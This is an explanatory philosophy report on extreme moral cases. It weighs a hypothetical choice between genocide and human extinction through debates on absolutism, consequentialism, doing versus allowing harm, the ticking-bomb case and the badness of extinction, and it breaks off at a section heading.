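# Extreme Cases in Ethics: Genocide, Human Extinction and the Limits of Moral Rules

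## The question and the ideas it needs

In moral philosophy, an extreme case is an imagined situation with so much at stake that a familiar moral principle, applied strictly, gives an answer few people can accept. Philosophers use such cases to find out what a principle commits its holders to. Most well-known cases are small in scale, such as the runaway trolley with five workers on the track and one on a siding. The case discussed here is much larger, setting the destruction of a people against the end of humanity.

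In its simplest form, the question involves a disaster that will kill every human being alive. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) reports a United Nations projection of about 8.3 billion people for July 2026. One person can stop the disaster, but only by destroying a people of 10 million, as a people, down to the last member. She has no third option and no doubt about the facts. This report calls this choice the trade. The 10 million are among the 8.3 billion, so they die whichever way she chooses. If she accepts the trade, the other 8.29 billion live, which is 829 people for each one she kills. If she refuses, no one commits genocide, but everyone dies.

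Many people hold both of the principles that conflict in this case. "Never commit genocide" requires them to refuse, while "bring about the best outcome" requires them to accept, on almost any view of what makes an outcome good. The two principles rarely conflict in practice, because a genocide is nearly always among the worst outcomes open to the people who commit it. Someone can therefore live by both for a lifetime without learning which she would give up.

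### Principles as axioms

In mathematics an axiom is a statement that one accepts without proof and from which one derives other statements. To treat a moral principle as an axiom is to state it without exceptions and let it settle every case it covers. A verdict then follows from two premises, the principle itself and a description of the act:

- No one may ever commit genocide. Destroying this people would be genocide. Therefore no one may destroy it.
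- Everyone must always do the act with the best outcome. Destroying this people has the best outcome available. Therefore the person who can do it must do it.

Both arguments are valid, so anyone who rejects a conclusion has to reject a premise. The trade is defined so that the act is genocide and nothing else will save anyone, which means a critic can't dispute the factual premises. A critic of the second argument could still dispute the word "best", which depends on a ranking of outcomes as well as on the facts. Nobody can keep both principles as axioms of one theory, because the theory would require and forbid the same act.

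An axiomatic ethical system is a moral theory that derives its verdicts from a few general principles that allow no exceptions. Such theories usually contain more claims than their slogans do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* breaks classic utilitarianism, the theory of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, into eleven claims. These include the claims that rightness depends only on consequences, that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and that a benefit to one person matters as much as a similar benefit to anyone else. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a theorist can keep one and drop the other. An unacceptable verdict therefore shows that at least one claim must be rejected, but not which one.

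### Outcomes, rules and limits

Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Suppose a woman promises her dying uncle that she will tend his roses every Saturday, and nobody else ever hears of it. A classic utilitarian thinks breaking a promise is wrong only because of its effects on people afterwards, so the promise itself gives her no reason to tend the roses. If she would do more good at a food bank on Saturdays, she should go there instead.

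Consequentialism alone can't settle the trade, because it needs a ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a deliberately absurd theory on which an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. That theory is also consequentialist, and its holders would have to settle the trade by working out how the number of goats would change without ranchers.

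Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about the best outcome. A deontologist can hold that the niece owes her uncle the roses even if giving to the food bank would do more good. The usual illustration is a case called Transplant, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes as well worn. Five of a surgeon's patients will die unless they get new organs, and a sixth, who is healthy, could supply them all if the surgeon killed him. If the killing has no further effects, a consequentialist who counts lives must conclude that the surgeon should kill the healthy patient. Most people recoil from that conclusion, and deontologists take their reaction seriously.

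A constraint is a rule that forbids a kind of act even when breaking the rule would prevent more acts of that kind. Suppose a teacher can stop two pupils from reading their classmates' diaries only by reading someone's diary herself. If the rule against reading other people's diaries is a constraint, she must not read it, even though reading it would result in one violation rather than two.

Absolutism goes further, holding that there is at least one constraint that no one may ever break, whatever the result. Someone who refuses to lie to a friend about a bad haircut is an absolutist about lying only if she would also refuse to tell a lie that would save a city. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher whom deontologists of every school claim as an ancestor, endorsed the saying *fiat iustitia, pereat mundus*, "do justice though the world perish". If only genocide could prevent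 human extinction, an absolutist about genocide would have to mean this literally, although people usually hear it as rhetoric. A deontologist need not be an absolutist, since she can also hold that constraints may be broken once enough is at stake.

### Doing harm and allowing it

If the person in the trade refuses, 8.3 billion people die, but she has not killed them. How much that should comfort her depends on how much the difference between doing harm and allowing it matters. In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels tested whether it matters with a pair of cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* takes as its starting point. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones means to drown his own cousin, but finds the boy unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought Smith's behaviour no worse than Jones's, and concluded that killing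 is in itself no worse than letting die.

Frances Kamm doubts that the two men are morally equivalent. She thinks that if killing the culprit would bring the child back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Quinn replied in 1989 that Rachels had tested the wrong thing. He holds that doing harm requires much more justification than allowing it, but that an unjustified letting die can still be as bad as an unjustified killing, and Jones had no justification. Quinn's reply seems more useful for the trade, where the whole dispute is about what could justify the act.

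Whether someone does harm or allows it does not depend simply on whether they move. An actor can spoil a performance by failing to turn up. A benefactor who phones her lawyer to cancel the payment that feeds a starving child has acted, yet some philosophers would say she lets the child die.

Consequentialists hold that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, so for them the trade comes down to comparing 10 million deaths with 8.3 billion. Almost all of their opponents think doing harm is worse, but they must then explain how much worse. Two versions of the trolley case suggest that the difference matters but isn't decisive. In Kamm's version, a bystander can turn a trolley away from five people and onto five others. If killing were no worse than letting die, she could do either, but it seems clear that she must leave the trolley alone. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's version, the siding holds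 only one person, and most people think the bystander may turn the trolley, killing one person rather than letting five die. This second judgement is less secure than its popularity suggests, because Thomson herself gave it up twenty-two years after she published the case.

### Genocide and human extinction

The Polish lawyer Raphäel Lemkin coined the word "genocide" in 1944. In law it now means any of certain acts committed with intent to destroy, wholly or partly, a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, "as such". The United Nations' *Definitions of Genocide and Related Crimes* includes acts that involve no killing, such as imposing measures to prevent births within the group. The International Court of Justice treats the ban as a peremptory norm, which means that no state may set it aside for any reason. To that extent the law already matches the absolutist's view of genocide,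 though its drafters did not have the trade in mind.

Human extinction is the end of humanity, whether by killing, by disaster or because no more children are born. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns finds the simplest definition, on which humanity is extinct when the last *Homo sapiens* has died, too simple. If a catastrophe left one man and one woman who could feed themselves but never rebuild the population, humanity would not yet be extinct by that definition, but this would hardly reassure people who worry about extinction. Torres notes in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025) that some futurists count any successors of ours as human, even wholly non-biological ones, so on their usage our species could vanish without human extinction having occurred. The choice of definition makes no difference in the trade, because the disaster leaves no survivors or successors.

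Torres also distinguishes the process of going extinct, including any death and suffering it involves, from the later state of being extinct, in which there are no people. Two people can agree that extinction would be bad while one is thinking of the process and the other of the state.

Humanity could go extinct without anyone killing anyone. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) lists asteroid impacts and exploding stars among the possible causes, alongside nuclear war and engineered disease. Human choices could also lead to extinction without violence. McKinnon (2017), in *Endangering Humanity*, imagines that most people come to accept the teachings of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, a real group, and stop having children. Within a hundred years only a few pockets of parents keep humanity going, yet each person has used a freedom that McKinnon counts as a central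 liberty right. The intentional killing of all human beings, usually called omnicide, is therefore only one of several routes to extinction.

### How a rule can permit a larger wrong

A principle against one wrong can fail to rule out a larger one for three unrelated reasons. People who argue about extreme cases often confuse these reasons.

Obeying a moral rule sometimes means allowing more of the wrong it forbids. Suppose a tyrant is about to destroy three peoples, and the only way to stop him is to destroy a fourth. Anyone who accepts "never commit genocide" as a constraint must let three genocides happen rather than commit one. This is how constraints are meant to work, not a fault in the rule's wording. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each person must obey such a norm, but nobody has to maximise how often people in general obey it. Critics find it paradoxical that,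 if a violation is bad, it could be right to let more of them happen.

A rule can also fail to cover a wrong larger than the one it names. On a strict reading of the legal definition, someone who poisoned the whole human race at random would not be committing genocide, because they would not be singling out the members of any group. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* argues that omnicide is distinct from both genocide and crimes against humanity, and needs its own convention. McKinnon proposes a broader offence, "postericide", which would cover intentional or reckless conduct capable of causing the near extinction of humanity.

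Lawmakers can close gaps of this sort by adding rules, but a rule against omnicide would not help with the trade. A person who refuses to destroy the 10 million does not commit omnicide, because the disaster causes the extinction. Only a duty to *prevent* extinction would apply to her, and that duty would conflict with the ban on genocide.

Finally, the larger wrong may best serve a principle's own aim. This can happen when the principle sets a goal to promote, such as "let there be as few genocides as possible", rather than a constraint on what each person does, such as "never commit genocide". One goal-based theory, which philosophers call a utilitarianism of rights, holds that an act is right if it minimizes violations of certain rights. Human extinction could achieve such goals, because an empty world contains no violated rights and no genocides.

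Someone whose only goal is to minimise genocides should refuse the trade, just as the absolutist does. Accepting it means one genocide now and perhaps others later among the survivors' descendants, while refusing it means there will never be another, because humanity dies out. Their agreement is a coincidence, since even with no disaster on the way, the person with this goal has a reason to wish humanity gone and the absolutist does not. If killing everyone at random does not count as genocide, she even has a reason to do it herself.

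### The question on a public forum

People outside academic philosophy have asked a version of this question in earnest. The Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, has a page titled *The Precipice*, after a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. The book argues for reducing existential risks, which are threats of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. One reader, whom the reply addresses as Jose, said he sympathised with what he took to be the utilitarianism of Ord and of Nick Bostrom, another philosopher of such risks. He asked what that philosophy would imply if a very clear way to minimise some existential risk required "a genocide of half or a significant subset of the population".

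His version differs from the trade in that half of humanity, more than 4 billion people, would die, and their deaths would lower a risk rather than guarantee a rescue. The word "genocide" is also looser here than in law, where an arbitrary half of the world's population is not a protected group.

The person who replied first rejected the premise, saying that neither Bostrom nor Ord puts forward a version of utilitarianism and that Bostrom is not a consequentialist at all. Ord does defend a form of consequentialism, but not as part of the argument for giving priority to existential risk. Both take seriously moral uncertainty, the possibility that the theory one favours is mistaken. The reply added that the dilemma is not specific to existential risk. One could also imagine that trillions of sentient beings exploited for human consumption could escape lives of suffering only if someone did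 something horrendous to innocent people. The reply said that "all reasonable moral theories, not just utilitarianism, must grapple with these dilemmas."

That last point is correct, and it means that rejecting consequentialism does not remove the problem. A deontologist who refuses the trade still has to defend letting everyone die. But the reply does not settle what Jose should do in the case he described. Moral uncertainty does not settle it either, since a person who is unsure which principle is true must still accept or refuse the trade.

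## How an extreme case tests a moral principle

Philosophers often use the method of cases to decide which of two conflicting principles to give up. In one small-scale example, a mob is about to riot over a murder, and the riot will kill many people. The town's sheriff can prevent it only by framing and hanging a man he knows to be innocent.

The first step is to state a principle precisely enough to settle the case. Here it is the consequentialist one, that everyone must always do the act with the best outcome. Next, the author of the case closes every way out. If a reader suggests sending for more deputies, none can arrive in time. If she objects that the truth would come out and ruin people's trust in the law, then nobody will ever find out. The principle now gives a verdict, that the sheriff must hang the innocent man. The reader compares this with her intuition, the judgement she makes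 about the case without deriving it from a theory. Most readers think he must not do it, which gives them the first of these two arguments:

- If everyone must always do the act with the best outcome, the sheriff must hang the innocent man. He must not hang him. Therefore it is false that everyone must always do the act with the best outcome.
- If everyone must always do the act with the best outcome, the sheriff must hang the innocent man. Everyone must always do the act with the best outcome. Therefore he must hang him.

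The second argument is the one a utilitarian might give, and both are valid. Which to accept depends on how confident a reader is in the premises. Under probability theory, if one claim implies another, nobody can consistently be more confident of the first than of the second. A reader who sees only a 5 per cent chance that the sheriff must hang the man can't give the principle more than a 5 per cent chance of being true. If she is unsure about the sheriff, the case gives her little reason to reject the principle.

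A utilitarian who shares the intuition can revise her principle. She might say that an act is right if it is allowed by the rules that would do the most good if everyone accepted them, and that a rule letting sheriffs frame people would do great harm. But the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare notes in *Moral Conflicts* (1978) that if the rules can be as specific as one likes, the revised principle is in effect the same as the old one. For example, a rule could let sheriffs frame people only when nobody will ever find out. So she also has to say how specific a rule can be, and her critics will then look for a new case.

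She can instead accept the verdict. *Slaves and Citizens* (2009) recounts how Hare did this with slavery. He imagined an island called Juba, where a benevolent elite runs slave plantations for the good of all, without cruel punishments. Free but poor people from a neighbouring island regularly ask to become slaves there. Hare agreed that it would be right not to abolish slavery on Juba, but added that real masters were unlikely to behave like this.

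Or she can reject the case because no sheriff could be sure of so much. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, advises against this in *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*. He tells readers to ask what they would do if they really faced the choice, because the aim is to separate what they value from what they believe. Doubts about the sheriff's information are beliefs, and they don't settle what he should do if that information were good. Rejecting a case is more reasonable when its stipulations are so strange that nobody can tell what they are being asked to judge.

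### Reflective equilibrium

The method doesn't determine in advance whether to revise the principle or the intuition. In 1971 the American philosopher John Rawls described a way of deciding, which he called reflective equilibrium. A person starts from the judgements she feels surest of, some about particular cases and some more general, and looks for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she changes whichever she is less willing to keep, then checks the change against everything else she believes. She stops, for the time being, when all her beliefs fit together. Rawls held that any belief could be revised, though some would be very hard to change.

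In the narrow version of this procedure, she only fits her own principles to her judgements. In the wide version, she also considers rival theories, the arguments for them, and any evidence from psychology or history about where her judgements came from. Stoner and Swartwood (2017), in *Fanciful Examples*, defend short, wholly invented cases as part of the wide version. They think the usual complaints are about the misuse of examples in general, including those from history and great novels.

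Hare thinks that relying on intuitions in this way is circular. Appealing to the intuitions someone grew up with won't answer her doubts about them, however well they fit together. He adds that a select enough audience will always share enough prejudices to support any solution. His example is South Africa, then under apartheid, where he thought an author could not defend liberal solutions by appealing to readers' intuitions.

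Some philosophers therefore give cases a smaller role. They think a case can suggest a principle or clarify its meaning, but the principle must be plausible in its own right. This view replaces intuitions about cases with intuitions about principles, and it is hard to see why the latter would be more reliable. For example, "Bring about the best outcome" sounds harmless, but it seems to require a sheriff to frame an innocent person if that would prevent a deadly riot.

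### Contradiction and unwelcome implication

Someone who considers an extreme case may discover that her principles contradict each other, so they can't all be true. Or she may discover that a consistent principle implies something she finds hard to accept. People often confuse these two discoveries. Karnofsky's essay, a dialogue between a utilitarian and a non-utilitarian version of himself, contains one of each.

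The utilitarian asks a non-utilitarian to compare three worlds. In world A, 5 billion future people have good lives, scored at 8 out of 10. World B has 5 billion people at 8.1 and another 5 billion at 7, and world C has 10 billion people at 8. The non-utilitarian has already said that adding people with good lives is neutral. He thinks B is better than A, because 5 billion people are slightly better off and the rest are extra people with fairly good lives. He thinks C is better than B, because half the people lose a little and the other half gain much more. It follows that C is better than A. But C is just A with twice as many people, so by his own view of adding people it should be no better. Whatever theory he favours, he has to give up one of these judgements.

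The utilitarian, who wants to maximise the total well-being of all persons, has a different problem. His principle implies that a world with 10^18 people suffering horribly could be better than a world with 10^18 flourishing people, if the first also had enough people whose lives were mediocre but worth living. This conclusion is unpleasant but not contradictory, so he accepts it and keeps his principle.

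Someone who is 90 per cent sure of a principle with an ugly implication has made no mistake, as long as she is at least as sure of the implication. She would be making a mistake if she were 90 per cent sure of each of two incompatible claims, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 100 per cent.

In the trade case, anyone who drops one of the two conflicting principles escapes the contradiction but must accept the unwelcome implication of the one they keep. Critics who say that utilitarianism would permit genocide in such a case have shown at most that it has an unwelcome implication, though they sometimes talk as if they had shown it to be incoherent. They still need to compare that implication with those of their own view.

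### The murderer at the door

The best-known contradiction of this kind comes from a case that Kant discussed in 1797. A murderer knocks at a door and asks whether the friend he is hunting is inside. The friend is. Suppose that silence would give the answer away, and that no help is near. The householder holds two principles, which lead to opposite conclusions:

- Never lie. Telling the murderer that the friend has left would be a lie. Therefore the householder must not tell him that.
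- Protect the innocent when you can. The householder can protect the friend by telling the murderer that the friend has left, and in no other way. Therefore the householder must tell him that.

The two principles contradict each other only when the case of the murderer is added, so anyone who holds both and admits that the case could happen has to revise at least one. Some philosophers say instead that both duties stand and that the householder will do wrong whatever he does. Hare disagrees, and quotes a sign he had heard of outside a Yorkshire church: "If you have conflicting duties, one of them isn't your duty." He objects that the philosophers' view is no use to someone trying to decide what to do, whom he compares to a rat in an insoluble maze.

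Kant kept the rule against lying. One can do so consistently by reading "when you can" as "when you can without doing wrong", so that the second principle no longer requires the lie. Kant also argued that a lie might not help. The friend might have slipped out of the house unseen, so that the lie sends the murderer straight to him, and the liar would then share the blame. Adding that the householder can see the friend under the table rules out this possibility. The rule is still consistent, but it has the unwelcome implication that the householder may not lie even to save the friend.

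Most people prefer to change the rule against lying. The simplest change, an exception for lies to murderers, is too narrow. Hare imagines smuggling a young woman out of East Berlin in his luggage because the police there want to force her to inform on her father and his friends. The guards who ask what is in his trunk aren't murderers, yet he is quite sure he ought to lie to them. An exception for any lie that prevents a serious wrong would cover both cases. But it might also cover a politician who lies to voters to keep a worse candidate out of office, so the principle would need more work. Another proposal is that deceiving a murderer isn't really lying, because he has no right to the truth. This moves the exception into the definition of a lie, but the exception still has to pass the same tests.

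A different repair treats both principles as reasons that count in every case but can be outweighed by stronger ones. The British philosopher W. D. Ross called duties of this sort prima facie duties. On this view, the householder has a real duty not to lie and a stronger duty to save his friend. This explains why Hare expects to feel guilty about a lie he is certain he ought to tell, and why he thinks he would be a morally worse man if he felt no guilt. But neither principle then settles a case by itself, so the householder also needs a way to tell which duty is stronger.

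### What extreme stakes reveal and hide

A philosopher can change one feature of an imagined case and hold everything else fixed, whereas no two historical events would match so closely. Jeff McMahan's *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy* describes one way to test whether a person's intentions can make an act wrong. The test compares two imagined people who make the same movements with the same consequences, except that one intends the harm as a means and the other only foresees it. If most people in a variety of cultures condemn only the first, that is some evidence that intentions matter.

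Raising the stakes tests whether someone who follows a rule in small matters, such as telling the truth about a friend's haircut, is an absolutist about it. An absolutist holds that the rule applies in every possible case, so a single exception refutes the position, and the obvious place to look for one is where following the rule would have the worst consequences. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *On the Ethics of Torture*, the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff uses extravagant hypotheticals for this purpose. The argument is that for any act someone considers always wrong, one can imagine a case in which a reasonable person would have to allow it.

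High stakes can also hide the real reason for a verdict. In the ticking bomb case, a captured terrorist has planted a bomb in a city, and only torture will make him reveal its location in time to defuse it. Most people think it is permissible to torture him, and the thousands of lives at stake seem to explain why. McMahan changes the case so that there is no bomb, and the terrorist's men are instead torturing one innocent person on his orders at an unknown location. He thinks it could still be permissible to torture the terrorist to find the victim, even if his torture were worse than what the victim would otherwise suffer. If McMahan is right, the number of lives at stake is not the main justification for torture in the original case. The terrorist has made it unavoidable that someone will suffer, and McMahan thinks that, as a matter of justice, it should be him.

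The trade could mislead in a similar way, because the 10 million will die whatever the person chooses. A reader who accepts the trade may think she is counting lives when she is responding to how little the victims have left to lose. The method can't isolate this factor, the one a critic would most like to test. If the case were changed so that the 10 million would survive the disaster, humanity would survive too, and the case would no longer be about extinction.

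Readers also have trouble imagining extreme cases. Hardly anyone can picture 10 million people, let alone 8.3 billion, and experiments suggest that concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. Even when a case stipulates that an outcome is certain, it is hard to feel that certainty. In real life, a man who announced that only genocide could save humanity would almost certainly be wrong and very dangerous, so a reader who recoils from the trade may be reacting to him instead.

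### Intuitions far from home

Hare has a general explanation of why intuitions fail in such cases. Everyday principles have to be simple enough to learn and broad enough to cover situations that differ in detail. He thinks people should choose these principles by weighting the good or harm they would do in each kind of case by how often it actually occurs. He compares this to deciding whether to wear a seat belt. Suppose belts reduce the risk of injury in 95 per cent of severe collisions and increase it in the other 5 per cent. A driver who wants to avoid injury should wear one, and a story about someone thrown clear of a burning car is no reason to stop.

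Hare thinks that critics of utilitarianism who bring up the sheriff make a related mistake. Well-brought-up people recoil from hanging the innocent, and they should, because in ordinary life that reaction leads them to the right act. But they can't rely on it to decide what the sheriff should do. Unusual cases require a slower kind of thinking, which Hare illustrates with an "archangel", a being with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses who can judge every situation afresh. He argues that the archangel would reach the same judgements as a utilitarian.

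This argument defends "never commit genocide" as a rule for the actual world, but an absolutist can't accept it, because the archangel's judgment overrides Hare's everyday principles whenever the two conflict. It is a weaker defense of utilitarianism, because the archangel's principle is supposed to hold in every possible situation, so a strange case is a fair test of it. The seat belt analogy also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a good result. Drivers agree that they want to avoid injury, but utilitarians and their critics disagree about whether the sheriff should care only about results.

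In 2011 the philosopher Jakob Elster asked how outlandish an imaginary case may be, and distinguished two objections to such cases. The first is that principles for guiding action in this world need not work in other worlds. The second is that people cannot apply their intuitions to very strange cases. The first objection fails when a principle's holders state it without exceptions. The second has to be judged case by case, by asking whether readers can work out what would happen and whether anything they know bears on it. By that standard the trade does better than a story about ray guns, because readers know what killing is and what it means for a people to disappear, though they have no experience of the numbers or the certainty involved.

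The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offered a psychological version of the worry in 2005. He started from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's work on heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually work but sometimes lead to mistakes. In one of their experiments, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who had cared deeply about discrimination. Many of them judged her more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They had answered the easier question of how well each description fitted her.

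Sunstein thinks moral intuitions often work in the same way. "Do not kill an innocent person, even to save others" is a good rule for a society because people who think such a killing is necessary are often mistaken or self-serving. In one of his exotic cases, which is close to the trade, Martians will destroy the world unless someone tortures a small child. The usual reasons for the rule are missing there, but the intuition stays just as firm. He finds it almost comic that philosophers invent odd cases and trust their intuitions about them, when psychologists invent such cases to make intuitions misfire.

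Sunstein admits that moral mistakes are harder to prove, because no rule shows that people are wrong about the sheriff in the way that the rules of probability show they are wrong about Linda. A deontologist can respond that utilitarianism is the heuristic, a short cut that usually works well but fails in the sheriff's case. Mikhail (2005), in *Moral Heuristics or Moral Competence?*, replies that researchers throughout the cognitive sciences use unfamiliar stimuli to build theories, and that trolley problems reveal the hidden structure of moral intuitions. He may well be right, but intuitions can reveal how people think without being accurate, just as an optical illusion reveals how people see while misleading them. Sunstein's argument gives readers a reason to be less sure of their intuitions about extreme cases, and therefore surer of the principles that those intuitions count against,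 but it doesn't establish how much surer.

### Questions that some philosophers refuse

Elizabeth Anscombe, the British philosopher who gave consequentialism its name in 1958, objected to treating certain acts as open to discussion. She allowed that circumstances can make some normally unjust acts just. Taking a man's machine without his permission usually wrongs him, but perhaps not if blowing it up would divert a flood. But she held that getting a court to execute a man one knows to be innocent is unjust whatever the circumstances. She did not want to argue with someone who really thinks, in advance, that it is an open question whether to rule this out, because "he shows a corrupt mind".

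Anscombe was gentler about people who had the same thought in an actual emergency, and considered them merely tempted. When she presented the paper, someone raised the case of a government that must execute an innocent man or face a war with hydrogen bombs. Anscombe replied that people who invent such cases assume that only two courses are open. In a real situation, she argued, nobody can rule out other options beforehand, such as stalling and arranging the victim's escape.

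That is good advice for governments, but whoever constructs the case can stipulate that escape is impossible, which raises the question again. A charge of corruption also does not show that the accused is wrong. *Two Cases of Moral Corruption* contrasts the remark with Anscombe's complaint, a year earlier, that Oxford philosophers flattered the spirit of the time. If, as that reading suggests, she wanted philosophers to challenge conventions and prejudices, she should have explained which convictions are exempt. An absolutist can examine the trade without doubting her answer, to learn what her principle commits her to.

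Bernard Williams described a similar refusal without accusing anyone. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, he imagines a man who finds some acts unthinkable, meaning that they would not occur to him as options. The man may also think that some situations are so monstrous that it is insane to expect moral reasoning to give an answer in them, and also insane, if not merely frivolous, to work out what he would do. A utilitarian always has an answer, even on what Williams calls "the difference between massacring seven million, and massacring seven million and one".

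Williams also explains how thinking about extreme cases might change people. Someone who admits that an atrocity could be justified in an extreme situation begins to compare extreme situations with one another. After a while, these situations seem to differ from ordinary ones only in scale, and it seems irrational not to count consequences everywhere. But he insists that someone can reject absolutism without becoming a consequentialist, so this shift is a psychological risk and not a logical necessity.

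Yet Williams relied on invented cases himself. In the most famous, soldiers in a South American town are about to shoot twenty villagers, and their captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim, a visiting botanist, shoots the other. Williams doubted that it was obvious, as utilitarians must think it is, that Jim should shoot. He also argued that anyone who refused to discuss imagined situations would soon be unable to discuss real ones, because people think about what to do partly by considering how things might have been different. The trade would save 8.29 billion people, but Williams's unbending man holds that in such a situation it no longer matters, morally, what happens.

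Refusing to use invented cases seems most justified when the subject is something people have actually suffered. Albie Sachs, whom the South African security police tortured under apartheid, told a conference that it would be "horrific" to debate torture through imaginary cases. McMahan thinks Sachs's own story moves people because he was an innocent and admirable man held by an unjust regime, and that it would move them as much in a novel. He asks them to imagine instead that the victim was a jailer for that regime, beaten for the keys to cells where opponents of apartheid were being tortured. Their reaction would probably change, although the violence would be much the same.

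Henry Shue, an American philosopher, had a more practical objection. In 1978 he conceded that he could not deny that torture would be permissible in a case just like the ticking bomb, but warned that "artificial cases make bad ethics". In *Torture in Dreamland* (2006), he argued that the example adds things that reality lacks, such as certainty that the prisoner is the right man and will quickly tell the truth. It also leaves out parts of real torture, such as trained torturers and the organisation that employs them. McMahan answers that people who kill in self-defence can never be quite certain either, and that this doesn't make all such killing wrong. He grants that the risk of error is generally much greater with torture.

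McMahan is right about principles, since if torture would be permissible in the imagined case, it is not always wrong, however unlikely the case. But it doesn't follow that any government should train torturers, so Shue is right about policy. *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics* adds that even if a real case has every feature that explained the verdict on the imaginary one, another feature may change the verdict. A person can therefore think it right to accept the trade as described and still resist any real official who claims to be facing it.

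## Whether extinction is worse than the death of almost everyone

The case for accepting the trade depends partly on how bad human extinction would be, and philosophers disagree about this even when they agree on the number of deaths. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The difference seems to be that others will outlive them, and philosophers disagree about why that should matter.

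### Parfit's comparison and a cleaner one

The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) raised this question on the last pages of *Reasons and Persons*. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to say the difference between peace and the first war, and later surveys support this prediction. He himself thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

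At today's population of 8.3 billion, the first war kills about 8.2 billion people, and the second kills the remaining 83 million as well. If only deaths count, the loss from the first war is 99 times the additional loss from the second. Parfit thought the additional loss was worse because he also counted the future it would prevent. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history lasted one day, everything so far would have taken less than a second. The 83 million survivors of the first war could continue that history.

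Parfit assumes that the survivors would recover. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, reports estimates that a species like ours needs between 150 and 40,000 members to persist, so there would be enough survivors to breed. But they might never rebuild a civilization, and in that case the two wars would differ less than Parfit thought.

Parfit expected two groups to agree with him for different reasons. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of the happiness that future people would have had. Others think the sum of happiness has little value. They care about science, the arts and progress towards a just world, and expect the highest achievements in these to come in future centuries. Parfit had especially high hopes for non-religious ethics, because he considered it the least advanced of these subjects.

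Answers to Parfit's question are hard to interpret. A person who picks the first difference may think that extinction adds no loss beyond the deaths, or that it adds an enormous loss that is still not as bad as 8.2 billion deaths. *How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?* (Kellis and Torres, 2025) includes a simpler test, devised by Torres. World A has 11 billion people and world B has 10 billion. The same catastrophe kills 10 billion people in each, leaving a billion survivors in world A and none in world B. Is the catastrophe worse in world B? If one man caused both catastrophes, did he do an additional wrong in world B?

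The number of deaths is now equal, so anyone who thinks world B suffered the worse catastrophe must think it matters that nobody survived. But the suffering could still differ. People in world B might realise that everyone is dying, and Torres argues that this knowledge could cause a despair that other disasters do not, since nobody could comfort a child by saying it isn't the end of the world. Survivors in world A would have to live with their grief. The test therefore works best if the catastrophe is too sudden for anyone to understand it and the survivors recover quickly.

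In economic models, people who might die soon have a reason to consume now instead of saving. According to *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), having children can at least partly offset this effect when the risk is to one person's life, but a risk of extinction always makes people more impatient. This finding is about how extinction risk affects the living, so it doesn't settle whether an empty world would itself be bad.

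### What happens after the last death

The two-worlds case separates being extinct from going extinct. Torres compares this distinction to the one between being dead and dying. Someone may fear a painful death without minding the thought of no longer existing, and someone else may dread both.

Torres illustrates the disagreement with a graph that plots how bad a catastrophe is against the number of deaths. Nearly everyone agrees that the line rises until the last person dies. On the equivalence view, the line then levels off, because extinction is bad only because of the deaths and suffering it involves. On the further-loss view, it jumps, because being extinct is bad too. Those who think extinction would be better than continued existence expect the line to fall.

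Torres, who holds the equivalence view with some qualifications, considers a war that kills everyone the worst possible catastrophe, because no other catastrophe could kill more people. But on the equivalence view, if everyone freely decided to have no children, and nobody suffered as a result, nothing bad would have happened.

The best argument for this view is that there can be no harm without a victim. Once the last person has died, nobody is left to be lonely or disappointed, and people who were never conceived do not exist to be deprived of anything. The philosopher Jan Narveson, who defends a view of this kind, favours making existing people happy but is neutral about creating new happy people.

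The difficulty is that most people think it would be wrong to conceive a child who was certain to live in agony, and the reason seems to be what her life would be like for her. Why, then, should a happy child's life not count in favour of conceiving her? McMahan presses this objection with a case about a distant planet. Humanity could settle it with a vast number of people, most of whom would have good lives, while a much smaller number would certainly have terrible ones. If the misery counts and the happiness doesn't, it would be wrong to settle the planet. The same reasoning seems to apply to the next generation on Earth, some of whom will also have terrible lives, so a view that was supposed to be neutral about a peaceful extinction would then favour it.

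In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Roberts (2025) agrees with McMahan that possible people matter for their own sakes, but replies that a person's loss counts against an outcome only if that person exists in it. The miserable child's suffering therefore counts against the world she is born into, while the happy child's loss doesn't count against a world in which she is never conceived. Roberts considers the choice to settle the planet from the point of view of each possible settler, who would have a much better chance of a good life than of a terrible one. Parents may take a gamble like that for a child they already have, so she concludes that settling the planet is permissible.

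Yet Roberts also thinks that the world with the settlers would be worse than the world where the planet stayed empty. If that holds for a distant planet, it presumably holds for Earth. A peaceful extinction would then be a better outcome than almost any realistic future, though nobody would be obliged to bring it about. Most defenders of neutrality would not want to accept this.

### Finneron-Burns and complaints from the living

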